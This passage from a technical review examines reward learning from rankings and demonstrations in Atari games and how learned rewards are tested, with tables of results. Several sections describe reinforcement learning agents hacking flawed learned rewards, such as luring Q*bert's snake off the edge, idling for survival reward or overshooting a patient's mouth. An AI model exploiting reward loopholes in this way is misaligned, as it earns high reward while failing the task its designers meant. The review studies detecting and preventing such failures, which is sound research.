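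Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, worked out a condition that guarantees an agent will beat the demonstrator. The true return that the demonstrator gives up, compared with the best policy, must be greater than

mismatch + 2 × largest reward error / (1 − γ),

where the mismatch measures how far the agent's play differs from the best play. If γ is 0.99 and the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.01, the second term is 2 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 2. A poor demonstrator, who might give up 50, leaves far more room for error than a good one who gives up 3. In Atari the condition is hard to check, because it depends on the largest error on any screen.

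The same paper estimates that each random comparison removes half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven would remove 99%. The estimate assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It also assumes random comparisons, and comparisons between stages of one agent's training are far from random. As the agent improves, it tends to play longer, score higher and get further in the game at the same time, so the ranking may not be enough to tell which of these the reward depends on.

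### Results in eight games

The table compares T-REX with GAIL and with behavioral cloning from observation, which must infer the demonstrator's actions. GAIL received the actions directly. It also received ten demonstrations as good as the best one, because it performed badly when trained on poor play.

| Game | Average recording | Best recording | T-REX | Cloning from observation | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
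| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.28 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX outscored the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four of them. It also outscored Ibarz and colleagues' agents in *Breakout*, *Q\*bert* and *Seaquest*, although those agents learned from thousands of comparisons and from demonstrations that scored 38 times as high on average as T-REX's. The two experiments used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the results do not show that rankings are better data.

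In *Hero*, the player must navigate a maze, blow up walls, destroy enemies and rescue people. Brown and colleagues attribute the score of zero to this complexity and to a learned reward that extrapolated poorly.

They tested whether the learned reward extrapolated by adding it up over whole games, including some that scored much higher than the best recording, and plotting the totals against the scores. In *Beam Rider*, *Breakout*, *Enduro*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*, the total kept rising with the score beyond the range of the recordings. The relationship was weaker in *Hero*, *Pong* and *Q\*bert*. A poor reward could explain why the agent failed in *Hero* and improved little in *Pong*, but the agent improved most in *Q\*bert*.

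### A high score from a poor reward in *Q\*bert*

In *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while avoiding enemies, including a snake called Coily. The T-REX agent learned to lure Coily into jumping off the edge repeatedly, scoring points each time. With this trick, which appeared in none of the demonstrations, it scored 32,346 points, 40 times as many as the best demonstration.

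The learned reward tracked the score poorly, so the network is unlikely to have assigned the trick a high reward because of its points. The high reward may have come from something that accompanies the trick, such as staying alive. The score alone therefore doesn't show that the network learned the aim of the game from 12 poor attempts.

Brown, Goo and Niekum also trained an agent on a reward of 1 for every step, which contains no information about any game. The agent scored 17,074 in *Q\*bert*, more than half of T-REX's score.

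Brown and colleagues also repeated the T-REX experiment with rankings by paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers watched pairs of videos from the same 12 recordings and picked the better performance, and the researchers took the majority of six answers for each pair. In *Q\*bert*, the majority agreed with the score in 75.9% of 58 comparisons. The agent trained on these rankings scored 66,082, twice as much as the agent trained on correct rankings.

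So the score was higher with worse information, and high even with none. Each figure comes from the best of three runs, so luck may account for some of the differences. A *Q\*bert* score in the tens of thousands is still poor evidence that a learned reward captures what the demonstrator was trying to do.

### How far survival explains the scores

The reward of 1 per step is also a useful baseline for the other games because it needs no demonstrations. The agents trained on it used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and number of frames as T-REX.

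| Game | Reward of 1 per step | T-REX, correct rankings | T-REX, crowd rankings | Accuracy of crowd rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,584 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63.0% |
| Breakout | 69 | 221 | 253 | 88.1% |
| Enduro | 0 | 587 | 0.03 | 58.6% |
| Hero | not tested | 0 | 2.5 | 77.6% |
| Pong | −5.3 | −2 | −13 | 79.6% |
| Q\*bert | 17,074 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 75.9% |
| Seaquest | 1 | 747 | 655 | 80.4% |
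| Space Invaders | 624 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 84.7% |

T-REX scored higher than its best demonstration in seven games. An agent rewarded only for surviving would have done the same in five of them, and in *Beam Rider* it also beat T-REX. Beating the demonstrator is therefore weak evidence of a good reward in those five games, although T-REX's large lead over the survival agent in *Breakout* suggests that its learned reward captured more than survival.

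*Enduro* and *Seaquest* provide better evidence that T-REX learned something other than a reward for survival from the rankings. An agent can prolong both games by doing nothing, so an agent rewarded only for survival would learn nothing useful.

The same difference may explain why inaccurate rankings ruined the result in *Enduro* but not in *Beam Rider*. In *Enduro*, the workers got about 34 of 58 comparisons right, when guessing would give 29, and the agent scored almost nothing. In *Beam Rider*, they got about 34 of 54 right, and the agent did as well as with correct rankings, perhaps because surviving is enough in that game. The paper's text puts the accuracy of the crowd rankings between 63% and 88%, but its table lists 58.6% for *Enduro*.

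In *Pong*, the learned reward came to favour long games without a clear winner. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so a score of −21 means a 0–21 loss after 21 points. The best recording, at −6, was a 15–21 loss after 36 points. Better losing players therefore play longer games, and a network trained only on losing games could easily learn to value length. The pattern reverses among winning players, because a perfect game ends 21–0 after 21 points. T-REX averaged −2, a narrow defeat of about 19–21. Christiano and colleagues' *Pong* agent also settled into endless rallies when all its comparisons came from early play.

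### Recordings by novice players

Brown and colleagues also tried T-REX on human play from Kurin and colleagues' dataset. They chose 12 recordings by novices for each of five games and ranked them by score. The table also includes the random-play scores Kanervisto and colleagues reported for the same games.

| Game | Random play | Best novice recording | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,600 | 0 |
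| Ms. Pac-Man | 173 | 1,360 | 551 |
| Q\*bert | 163 | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 159 | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 22,622 | 4,210 | 20,000 |

T-REX outscored the best novice in three games, but two of these wins are weak evidence of success. In *Video Pinball*, both T-REX and the novice scored below random play. In *Q\*bert*, T-REX scored less than half as much as an agent rewarded for survival. The win in *Space Invaders* is the most convincing because T-REX also beat the survival baseline of 624. T-REX failed in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, which, like *Hero*, involve navigating a maze while pursuing several goals.

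### D-REX makes its own rankings

Rankings can be produced without human judgment. On simulated robots, T-REX also worked when the researchers ranked recordings by how late in an agent's training they came. D-REX, the method in Brown, Goo and Niekum's paper, needs only unranked demonstrations. It clones the demonstrator, then gradually makes the clone worse by replacing more and more of its actions with random ones.

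If the clone picks the best action with probability β and a fraction ε of its actions are random, the chance of a wrong action is approximately

1 − β(1 − ε).

With β = 0.8, the chance is 0.22 at ε = 0.02, 0.6 at ε = 0.5 and 1 at ε = 1. The formula assumes many possible actions and does not account for how one error leads to another. D-REX plays 20 games at each of five noise levels, ranks games with less noise above games with more, and trains a reward on clips from these games, as T-REX does. Outcomes that become rarer as noise increases are probably ones the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

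Brown and colleagues tested D-REX with ten recordings of each game by a partly trained agent.

| Game | Best recording | Clone | GAIL | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 0.3 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 62 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 738 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 554 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 365 | 1,123 |

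D-REX outscored both the best demonstration and an agent trained on a constant reward of 1 per step in every game except *Pong*, where it lost to opponents that the demonstrator usually beat. In *Q\*bert*, the D-REX agent exploited what the paper calls a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, so its score there is no better evidence than T-REX's.

The researchers also added four recordings in which the player does nothing and ranked them below all the others. Without these, agents sometimes sat at the start screen and collected a small reward for staying alive. The ranking is sensible in most games, but it gives the method information about the task that came from neither the demonstrator nor the noise.

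### Bayesian REX and policies that exploit the reward

T-REX and D-REX each settle on one reward, although many rewards fit the same ranking. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, keep a large sample of these rewards and measure how much they disagree. Their method, Bayesian REX, first trains a network to summarise each screen in 64 numbers, or features. The network practises on tasks such as predicting the next screen and guessing the time between two screens, as well as on the ranking itself. A candidate reward is then a weighted sum of the features, and its return over a recording is

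w · φ(s₁) + w · φ(s₂) + … = w · Φ,

where w is the list of weights, φ(s) is the list of features for screen s, and Φ is the sum of the features over the recording. The computer calculates Φ once, so it can test a new set of weights almost instantly. A random search visits sets of weights more often the better they explain the 66 comparisons, and it takes five minutes on a laptop to produce 100,000 of them.

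To judge a policy, the researchers average Φ over 100 of its games and multiply the result by each set of weights, which gives one return per set. The mean of these returns is the best guess, and the 5th percentile is a cautious estimate.

Brown and colleagues used this to test whether the method could detect reward hacking. They compared an idle policy that never presses a button with agents that play the game. The *Breakout* agent in the table trained on the most probable learned reward.

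| Policy | Game score | Mean learned return | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained agent | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider, idle | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout, trained agent | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
| Breakout, idle | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Breakout, trained agent, two rankings added | 401 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Breakout, idle, two rankings added | 0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

In *Beam Rider*, the idle policy survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps. It earns about 0.001 of learned reward per step, compared with 0.019 for the agent that plays, but it lasts 34 times as long and so gets nearly twice the total learned reward. The problem shows up in the 5th percentile, because some plausible rewards strongly penalise doing nothing.

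In *Breakout*, the cautious estimate wrongly rated the agent that scores 401 as riskier than the one that scores nothing. The best recording scored only 32, so the ranking contained no evidence about the upper rows of bricks, and some plausible rewards penalized breaking them. After the researchers added one game by each policy to the ranking, with the good one at the top and the idle one at the bottom, the estimates came out in the right order. In *Seaquest*, the idle policy looked good on both measures until the researchers added a recording of it. The check can therefore miss reward hacking when all the plausible rewards are wrong in the same way, and fixing this requires someone to notice the behaviour and rank it.

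Recordings of human play gave clearer evidence that the learned rewards reflect more than survival. In *Beam Rider*, one person made separate recordings of playing well, playing badly, pretending to play while avoiding hitting enemies, and flying into enemy fire without shooting. All four recordings lasted 1,000 steps, so length could not affect the ranking. The mean learned returns were 12.4, 10.7, 8.4 and 6.6, which matched the order of the game scores (1,092, 396, 176 and 0). In *Enduro*, the method also ranked good driving first and deliberate ramming last.

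Bayesian REX agents outscored the best demonstration in all five games tested, and the better of the method's two versions beat T-REX in three of them. In *Enduro*, an agent trained on the average of the sampled rewards scored 488, while one trained on the single most probable reward scored 135, so rewards that fit the ranking almost equally well can evidently produce very different agents.

### Later ranking methods

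A ranking shows which of two games is better but not by how much. Li, Pan and colleagues (2023) add an estimate of this gap to D-REX in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*. They assume that the difference in return between two noisy clones is roughly proportional to the difference in their noise levels, and they train the reward network to represent play from similar noise levels similarly. The network is a transformer that reads 20 steps of play at once instead of scoring each observation alone.

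| Game | Best recording | D-REX | Transformer without gap estimate | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,092 | 4,675 | 5,321 | 6,157 |
| Breakout | 230 | 234 | 261 | 262 |
| Pong | 20 | 1.3 | 19.8 | 17.8 |
| Q\*bert | 875 | 21,934 | 45,284 | 125,903 |
| Seaquest | 780 | 773 | 818 | 995 |
| Space Invaders | 880 | 806 | 1,388 | 1,641 |

The full method outscored D-REX in all six games, and the transformer accounts for much of the gain. The gap estimate made no difference in *Breakout* and slightly lowered the score in *Pong*. It had its largest effect in *Q\*bert*, where Li and colleagues say both D-REX and their own method used the known loophole. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between learned and true returns, but they measured it on a simulated robot, not in an Atari game.

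Their assumption about gaps is stronger than the theorem they offer to support it. The theorem limits how much the returns of two similar policies can differ, but very different policies can still have the same return. In *Pong*, for example, a clone that takes random actions 75% of the time and one that always does might both lose 21–0.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) questions ranking demonstrations by added noise, because more noise may not always make play worse in more complex tasks. Its method estimates the skill of each demonstrator from a mixed set of recordings, without rankings from people or from added noise. The paper also objects that T-REX and D-REX optimise a fixed reward, which can mislead an agent on screens that don't appear in the demonstrations. An agent that plays much better than its demonstrators will often reach such screens, as the *Breakout* agent did when it broke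 through to the upper rows.

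## Tests made on the learned reward itself

An agent's score depends on its training as well as its reward, so researchers have tested learned rewards more directly. They have compared a reward's output with the game's points, trained new agents on a frozen reward, altered the screens shown to the reward network, and changed the game. A reward can pass one of these tests and fail another; in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, the learned reward for *Montezuma's Revenge* agreed well with the score, but a new agent trained on it did badly.

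### Comparing learned and true totals

The simplest check is how well the reward network fits its labels, but the loss is hard to interpret because its lowest possible value depends on how many comparisons are ties. Even a perfect prediction of a tie gives a loss of 0.69, so if nine in ten comparisons are ties, the average loss cannot fall below about 0.62. Ibarz and colleagues found that the loss came fairly close to this minimum in games such as *Breakout* and *Private Eye*, but stayed 50% to 100% above it in *Hero*, *Q\*bert* and *Seaquest*. In *Enduro* it was more than four times the minimum.

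The learned *Enduro* reward was nevertheless good, and its output followed the score closely. The game awards points continuously at a rate that depends on the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips may differ by one point, and the synthetic labeller always picks the higher-scoring clip. The network did not learn these tiny differences, but it did learn that crashes are bad.

Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned reward directly with the true reward. After a successful run, they fixed the agent and the reward network, then summed each reward over stretches of 25 decisions (1.7 seconds) and 1,000 decisions (67 seconds). They plotted each stretch as a point, with the true total on one axis and the learned total on the other. If the two rewards differ only in scale and by a constant at each step, the points form a straight line.

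Rewards learned from synthetic labels generally agreed well with the score, especially over longer stretches. Those learned from human labels did not agree with it in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the contractors had favoured ball hits or punished deaths. In *Q\*bert*, the human-label reward did not distinguish covering one tile from covering two within a short clip, but it agreed well with the score over 1,000 decisions. *Hero* showed a similar pattern.

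A learned reward matches the true reward more easily over long stretches of play than over short clips, because errors in timing cancel out. Suppose picking up a jewel earns 1 point and each jewel is five steps away, but the learned reward gives 0.2 for each step towards a jewel and nothing for picking it up. If the agent collects ten jewels in 1,000 decisions, both totals are 10. In a short clip that contains only the first three steps towards a jewel, the learned total is 0.6 and the true total is 0.

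A new agent could exploit this reward by stepping forwards and backwards. It would earn 0.2 on every second step, or 100 over 1,000 decisions, without picking up any jewels. Potential shaping would prevent this by subtracting 0.2 for each step away, but a reward network may not learn to do so if the clips never show an agent turning back. The 1,000-decision graph does not reveal this problem, because the agent that produced it always picks up the jewels. Ibarz and colleagues say that the looser agreement over short stretches makes a learned reward exploitable in games where an agent can collect badly timed rewards in this way.

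The whole-game totals that Brown and colleagues plotted for T-REX can hide timing errors in the same way. Most of the more recent agreement tests use tasks other than Atari games. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* measures the correlation between learned and true rewards on six simulated robot tasks, for several kinds of feedback at different noise levels.

Researchers can extend an agreement test by deliberately including strange play. An early paper on Bayesian REX, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), suggested that cautious estimates of the learned return might expose reward hacking. Brown and colleagues later tried this on a *Beam Rider* policy that stays alive by darting from side to side. The policy scored 2.2 points on average, but its mean learned return was 28.8, and the cautious estimate, the 5th percentile, was 10.2. The cautious estimate for an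 idle agent in the same game had been far below zero.

### Training a new agent on a frozen reward

Freezing a reward and training a new agent on it is a harsher test, because training pushes the new agent toward whatever the reward overvalues. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward from the best run in each of their nine games and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million decisions. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though it had a finished reward from the start and the original had trained on one that was still changing. It did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*.

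For these three games, they plotted the learned and true returns during one training run each. Once the agents found loopholes in the learned reward, the learned return rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. The fault must lie in the learned reward, because the agents were getting better at earning it, which rules out weak reinforcement learning, and the labels came from the game's own points, which rules out human error.

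The rewards for *Hero* and *Montezuma's Revenge* had both agreed well with the score over 1,000 decisions. The graphs showed this agreement on the original agent's play, but the new agent played differently.

The endless rallies of Christiano and colleagues' *Pong* agent are simpler to explain, because all 5,500 comparisons used to train its reward showed untrained play. The frozen rewards of 2018 were learned from comparisons at every stage of training, including skilled play, and some of them still failed. Their 6,800 comparisons covered at most 340,000 of the original agent's 50 million decisions, and none of the situations that only a different agent would reach.

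A reward can pass the frozen-reward test and still have loopholes, because the new agent may not have found them yet. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a case outside Atari. Its method uses people's preferences to correct a flawed reward. New agents trained on the corrected rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and glucose monitoring. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when the new agent trained for much longer than the agents had during the repair. The paper recommends training a new agent for the same number of steps as in the repair, which in effect stops training before the agent finds the flaw.

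### Why continued labelling helped

In normal training, an exploit appears in the clips once the agent uses it often. The labeller marks those clips down, the reward network learns to give the exploit less reward, and the agent has to try something else. Ibarz and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs designed to fool it. They found persistent reward hacking only when the labelling had stopped, and concluded that continued feedback is effective at preventing it in Atari games.

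The correction can be slow, however. On their full schedule, the labeller compares about 53 pairs of clips after each round of 100,000 decisions at the start of training, but only about five at the end. Five comparisons show ten clips. If an exploit takes up 1% of the agent's play, the chance that at least one of the ten clips shows it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10.

If an exploit takes up half of the agent's play, the chance that the labeller sees it is 99.9%. Late in training, an exploit may have to become common before the labeller sees it. Ibarz and colleagues observed temporary drops in the score while the learned reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

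The labeller also has to recognise the exploit as a mistake. Continued labelling did not stop the *Pong* agents from dropping the ball for an easy hit, because a clip of that hit looks good to a labeller watching for hits.

Even when continued labelling works, the resulting reward may be useless for training other agents. McKinney and colleagues argue that if a reward works only for the agent that trained alongside it, the method has really learned a policy from preferences, using the reward function as a training aid. This matters to someone who later wants to train a better agent on the same reward, but not to someone who needs only that policy in that game.

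### Retraining tests outside Atari

Ibarz and colleagues described their frozen-reward test in about half a page. McKinney and colleagues studied what makes such failures more or less likely, using synthetic labels on simpler tasks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of labelling while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. They learned ten rewards at each setting and trained five new agents on each reward.

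With more training, the first agent ran better, but the new agents ran worse. Ranking the rewards by the first agent's return would therefore have put them in the wrong order. Most of the clips in the longest runs showed good running, and McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward network therefore learned little about the poor and mediocre movement every new agent starts with.

They also tested a small world with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The first agents seldom went outside, so the data included little from the outside room, and a reward network could by chance assign a high reward to some spot there. With a single network, some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward. With the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first.

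Averaging helps because the networks make their mistakes in different places. Suppose each of five networks wrongly gives a reward of 5 to a different outside spot and 0 to the other four. The average at each spot is then 1. An agent that can earn 2 by staying inside would leave if it followed any one network, but would stay if it followed the average.

Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward network, so averaging several networks might have made their frozen rewards safer. McKinney and colleagues did not test this on Atari, and they caution that remedies found in small experiments may not work in larger ones.

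A learned reward can also predict nearly every comparison correctly and still train a bad agent. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this reward misidentification in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They learned rewards for three simulated robot arms from 52,326 comparisons per task. To rule out weak reinforcement learning as the cause, they checked whether the agent trained on the learned reward earned a higher return under that reward than an agent trained on the true reward did.

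| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Learned return, agent trained on learned reward | Learned return, agent trained on true reward | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward rated the worse agent higher. This happened with the feeding robot even though its learned reward was 97.6% accurate. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached the patient's mouth from the front, so a reward for moving the spoon further in that direction fit the comparisons about as well as a reward for getting close to the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and towards the back of the patient's head. New comparisons drawn from the same kind of recordings could not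 reveal the mistake, because the spoon was hardly ever behind the head in those either.

Irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. The reaching task's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the robot's movements, but the reward network also received joint angles and speeds. Removing these extra inputs greatly improved the agent. An Atari screen also contains many potentially irrelevant details, although Tien and colleagues did not test any Atari games.

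Retraining can also show that a reward is better than its first agent's performance suggests. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) infers rewards from Arctic shipping routes. An agent trained alongside its reward reached 4.2% of new destinations, while random choices reached 8.9%. A new agent trained on the frozen reward reached 59.2%, and one trained on a frozen GAIL discriminator reached 61.7%. In theory, a fully trained discriminator gives every action the same reward, so this one was presumably not fully trained.

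*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports experiments that froze a reward network after an initial period and let the agent continue training. Freezing the network was enough when it had already captured the true reward, but otherwise the agent exploited the reward and its performance collapsed. Someone with only the frozen reward cannot tell in advance which outcome to expect.

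### What a reward network responds to

Retraining can show that a reward is faulty without showing what is wrong with it. Michaud and colleagues used occlusion maps to examine learned rewards. To make each map, the software blurs one small region of the screen, measures how much the reward network's output changes, and repeats this across the whole image. The network is most sensitive to the regions where blurring changes its output most.

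For each game, they trained a reward network by regression to predict the true reward from screens of expert play. This is easier than learning from comparisons or demonstrations, so they expected it to produce better reward functions.

In *Breakout*, the network was most sensitive to the area around the ball. A point is likely when the ball is close to the bricks and moving towards them. In *Seaquest*, the network was most sensitive to the score display. This difference arises because *Seaquest* shows the new score in the same frame that comes with the reward, while *Breakout* shows it one step later, too late to help with the prediction. The network receives four frames at a time, so in *Seaquest* it only has to detect that the digits have changed.

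Michaud and colleagues then removed the score from the screen without retraining the reward networks. The *Breakout* network's output stayed the same, but the *Seaquest* network's became much noisier. They also trained new agents for 10 million steps with and without the score display. The last column shows the agent's return on the learned reward as a share of the return on the true one.

| Game and screen | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Share |
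|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

These results do not reveal that the *Seaquest* reward depended on the display. Its agent lost 24% of its score without the display, while the *Breakout* agent lost 37% even though its reward had not changed. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, so part of the loss may come from the agents' own use of the digits or from variation between runs. The noisy *Seaquest* reward still trained an agent that played better than random, so someone who looked only at the scores could easily conclude that the network had learned the game.

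Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score display in tests of reward learning, and Ibarz and colleagues had already replaced it with a black background. Real tasks have no on-screen counter that shows when the person is satisfied.

A simpler experiment shows how a learned reward can compute the wrong thing and still work. In a small grid world, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square, which appears in the top left or bottom right corner and is covered by the agent when it gets there. A saliency map, which marks the inputs a network is most sensitive to, suggested that the reward network used only the screen after each move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to give 0 if a goal is visible and 1 if none is.

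They tested the guess with screens that the game would never produce.

| Altered screen | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent has just reached one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, agent has just reached one | 1 | Negative |

The network was detecting that the goal was missing from view. In the original game, this is equivalent to the agent reaching the goal, because the goal disappears only when the agent covers it.

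Michaud and colleagues next put a goal in both corners and trained new agents in this changed world. The learned reward was now about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so its values were wrong almost everywhere. But the agents did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still earned more than anything else they could do. The researchers then imagined an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it. An agent trained on this reward would go straight to the object and earn nothing.

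Saliency maps and tests on altered screens can show that a reward's output will change, but not whether the change matters for the agent's behavior. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant changes its outputs without changing which behavior is best. Swapping the values of the best and second-best outcomes may change the outputs very little, yet make the agent perform much worse. Michaud and colleagues also warn that these methods can miss faults and so may give a false sense of security.

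### From a saliency map to an explanation

People readily infer what a network has learned from a bright patch on a saliency map. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 saliency-based claims about agents. Forty of them offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

They tested three such explanations on trained agents, using versions of *Breakout* and *Amidar* that let them move objects and change the score. In *Breakout*, the map highlighted the area around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent was aiming for it. If so, the bright patch should have followed the tunnel when they moved the bricks sideways. The patch grew brighter when the bricks moved one way and dimmer when the bricks moved the other, so the tunnel's position on the screen also mattered.

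In the maze game *Amidar*, the score display was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes hurt the agent's play, by different amounts, but the maps looked much the same throughout, so they could not show how the display affected the agent. The third explanation, that the agent watches for nearby enemies, also failed, because an enemy's brightness on the map was almost unrelated to its distance from the player's character.

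Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by changing the game. Blurring is a poor test by itself because it produces images the game would never show, and a network's response to them may be weak evidence of how it responds to real ones.

All three case studies concern policies, but the same caution applies to reward networks. By this standard, Michaud and colleagues have stronger evidence for their *Seaquest* claim than for their *Breakout* claim. Removing the *Seaquest* score disrupted the reward, as expected from the map. Removing the *Breakout* score showed that the reward did not depend on the score display, but it did not show that the reward followed the ball. Moving the ball while leaving everything else in place would test that directly.

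A map can also fail to reveal a shortcut. Delfosse and colleagues report that maps for the *Pong* agents that relied on the opponent's paddle highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one might expect of a competent player. They found the shortcut only by stopping the opponent.

### Changing the game

Delfosse and colleagues alter games in this way by overwriting values in the console's memory. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced their tool with 50 variations on 16 games, and the tool is now in regular use. For example, *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on 13 Atari games and then tested them on altered versions.

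Both papers test finished policies, and a policy's failure in an altered game is weak evidence about its reward. For example, the agents that relied on the opponent's paddle did so even though they had trained on the game's real points. Tien and colleagues likewise note that an agent can learn the wrong lesson from a perfect reward if two things always occur together during training.

Testing whether a learned reward transfers to an altered game requires training again in that game. In *Freeway* with the cars stopped, for example, a researcher could train one new agent on the frozen learned reward and another on the game's points, which the emulator would still supply. A learned reward based on crossing the road should work as well as before, but one based on dodging traffic would give the agent nothing to aim for. Comparing the two agents would show whether a poor result came from the reward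 or from the difficulty of the altered game.

Michaud and colleagues' *Seaquest* experiment is a mild version of this test, since they changed the game's display but not its rules. Recent Atari work on preferences has not focused on such tests. Yang and colleagues collected human labels for five games, but they judged their method by the scores of the agents it trained.

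## How the test protocol changes the score

Two groups can run the same learning method on the same game and report different scores because they end episodes differently, hide different parts of the screen or summarise their runs differently. Some of these choices also give the agent task information that no person supplied.

### Rewards that favour long or short games

An agent normally earns no reward after a game ends, so a reward that is always positive favours staying alive and one that is always negative favours losing quickly. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues found this bias in adversarial imitation, where the reward depends on the discriminator's output.

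The reward formula can favor longer or shorter games regardless of what the demonstrator did. Suppose an agent imitates so well that the discriminator's output, D, is 0.5 at every step. Under one common reward, −log(1 − D), each step earns 0.693, so a game of 1,000 steps earns 693 and a game of 200 steps earns 139. If the reward is log D instead, each step earns −0.693, and the agent scores higher in the shorter game.

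| Reward | Each step, D = 0.5 | 200 steps, D = 0.5 | 1,000 steps, D = 0.5 | Each step, D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.693 | 139 | 693 | 0.105 |
| log D | −0.693 | −139 | −693 | −2.303 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.197 |

AIRL uses the reward in the last row, which can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's play, so its output D is low and the reward is mostly negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents often respond by ending the episode early instead of imitating the demonstrator.

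A reward that is always positive can also make an agent dawdle. In an example from the same paper, the demonstrator moves from a first state to a second and then to a goal, which ends the episode. A second policy makes the first move, steps back, and only then follows the demonstrator's route to the goal. The best discriminator for telling these two apart gives a D of 0.5 for the first move, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the step back. The rewards are then 0.693, 1.099 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route returns

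0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78,

and the detour returns

0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44.

The agent therefore earns more by taking the detour than by copying the demonstrator exactly.

Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by learning a reward for the time after the game, so that the demonstrations determine whether a longer game is better. Their software adds an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the game ends and never leaves, and the discriminator trains on this state as well as the others. Suppose the software extends every recording to 1,200 steps, and the demonstrator's games last 1,000 steps while the agent's games last 200. The demonstrator spends a sixth of its steps in the absorbing state and the agent five sixths, so D there is 1/6 and each step earns −log(5/6) = 0.18. Play that matches the demonstrator's earns 0.693 a step, so the agent has a reason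 to survive. If the lengths were swapped, D would be 5/6 and each step in the absorbing state would earn 1.79, so the agent would have a reason to end the game.

The paper's experiments use simulated robots, but one of its warnings also applies to Atari. When the reward is always positive, reinforcement learning can often solve the task regardless of how accurately the discriminator classifies the play, so a good result is hard to attribute to the learned reward. T-REX's results are hard to interpret for the same reason, because its rewards were also always positive.

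### Playing to game over or for a fixed time

How the final test ends also affects the score, even after training is finished. *AtariBench* compares two ways of scoring Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the vision-language models it tests. In the first, a run lasts until the game is over. In the second, a run lasts 30 seconds, and a new game starts immediately if the model loses before then.

| Game | Scoring | Runs | Mean score | Standard error | Standard deviation |
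|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | To game over | 30 | 70.0 | 6.6 | 36.3 |
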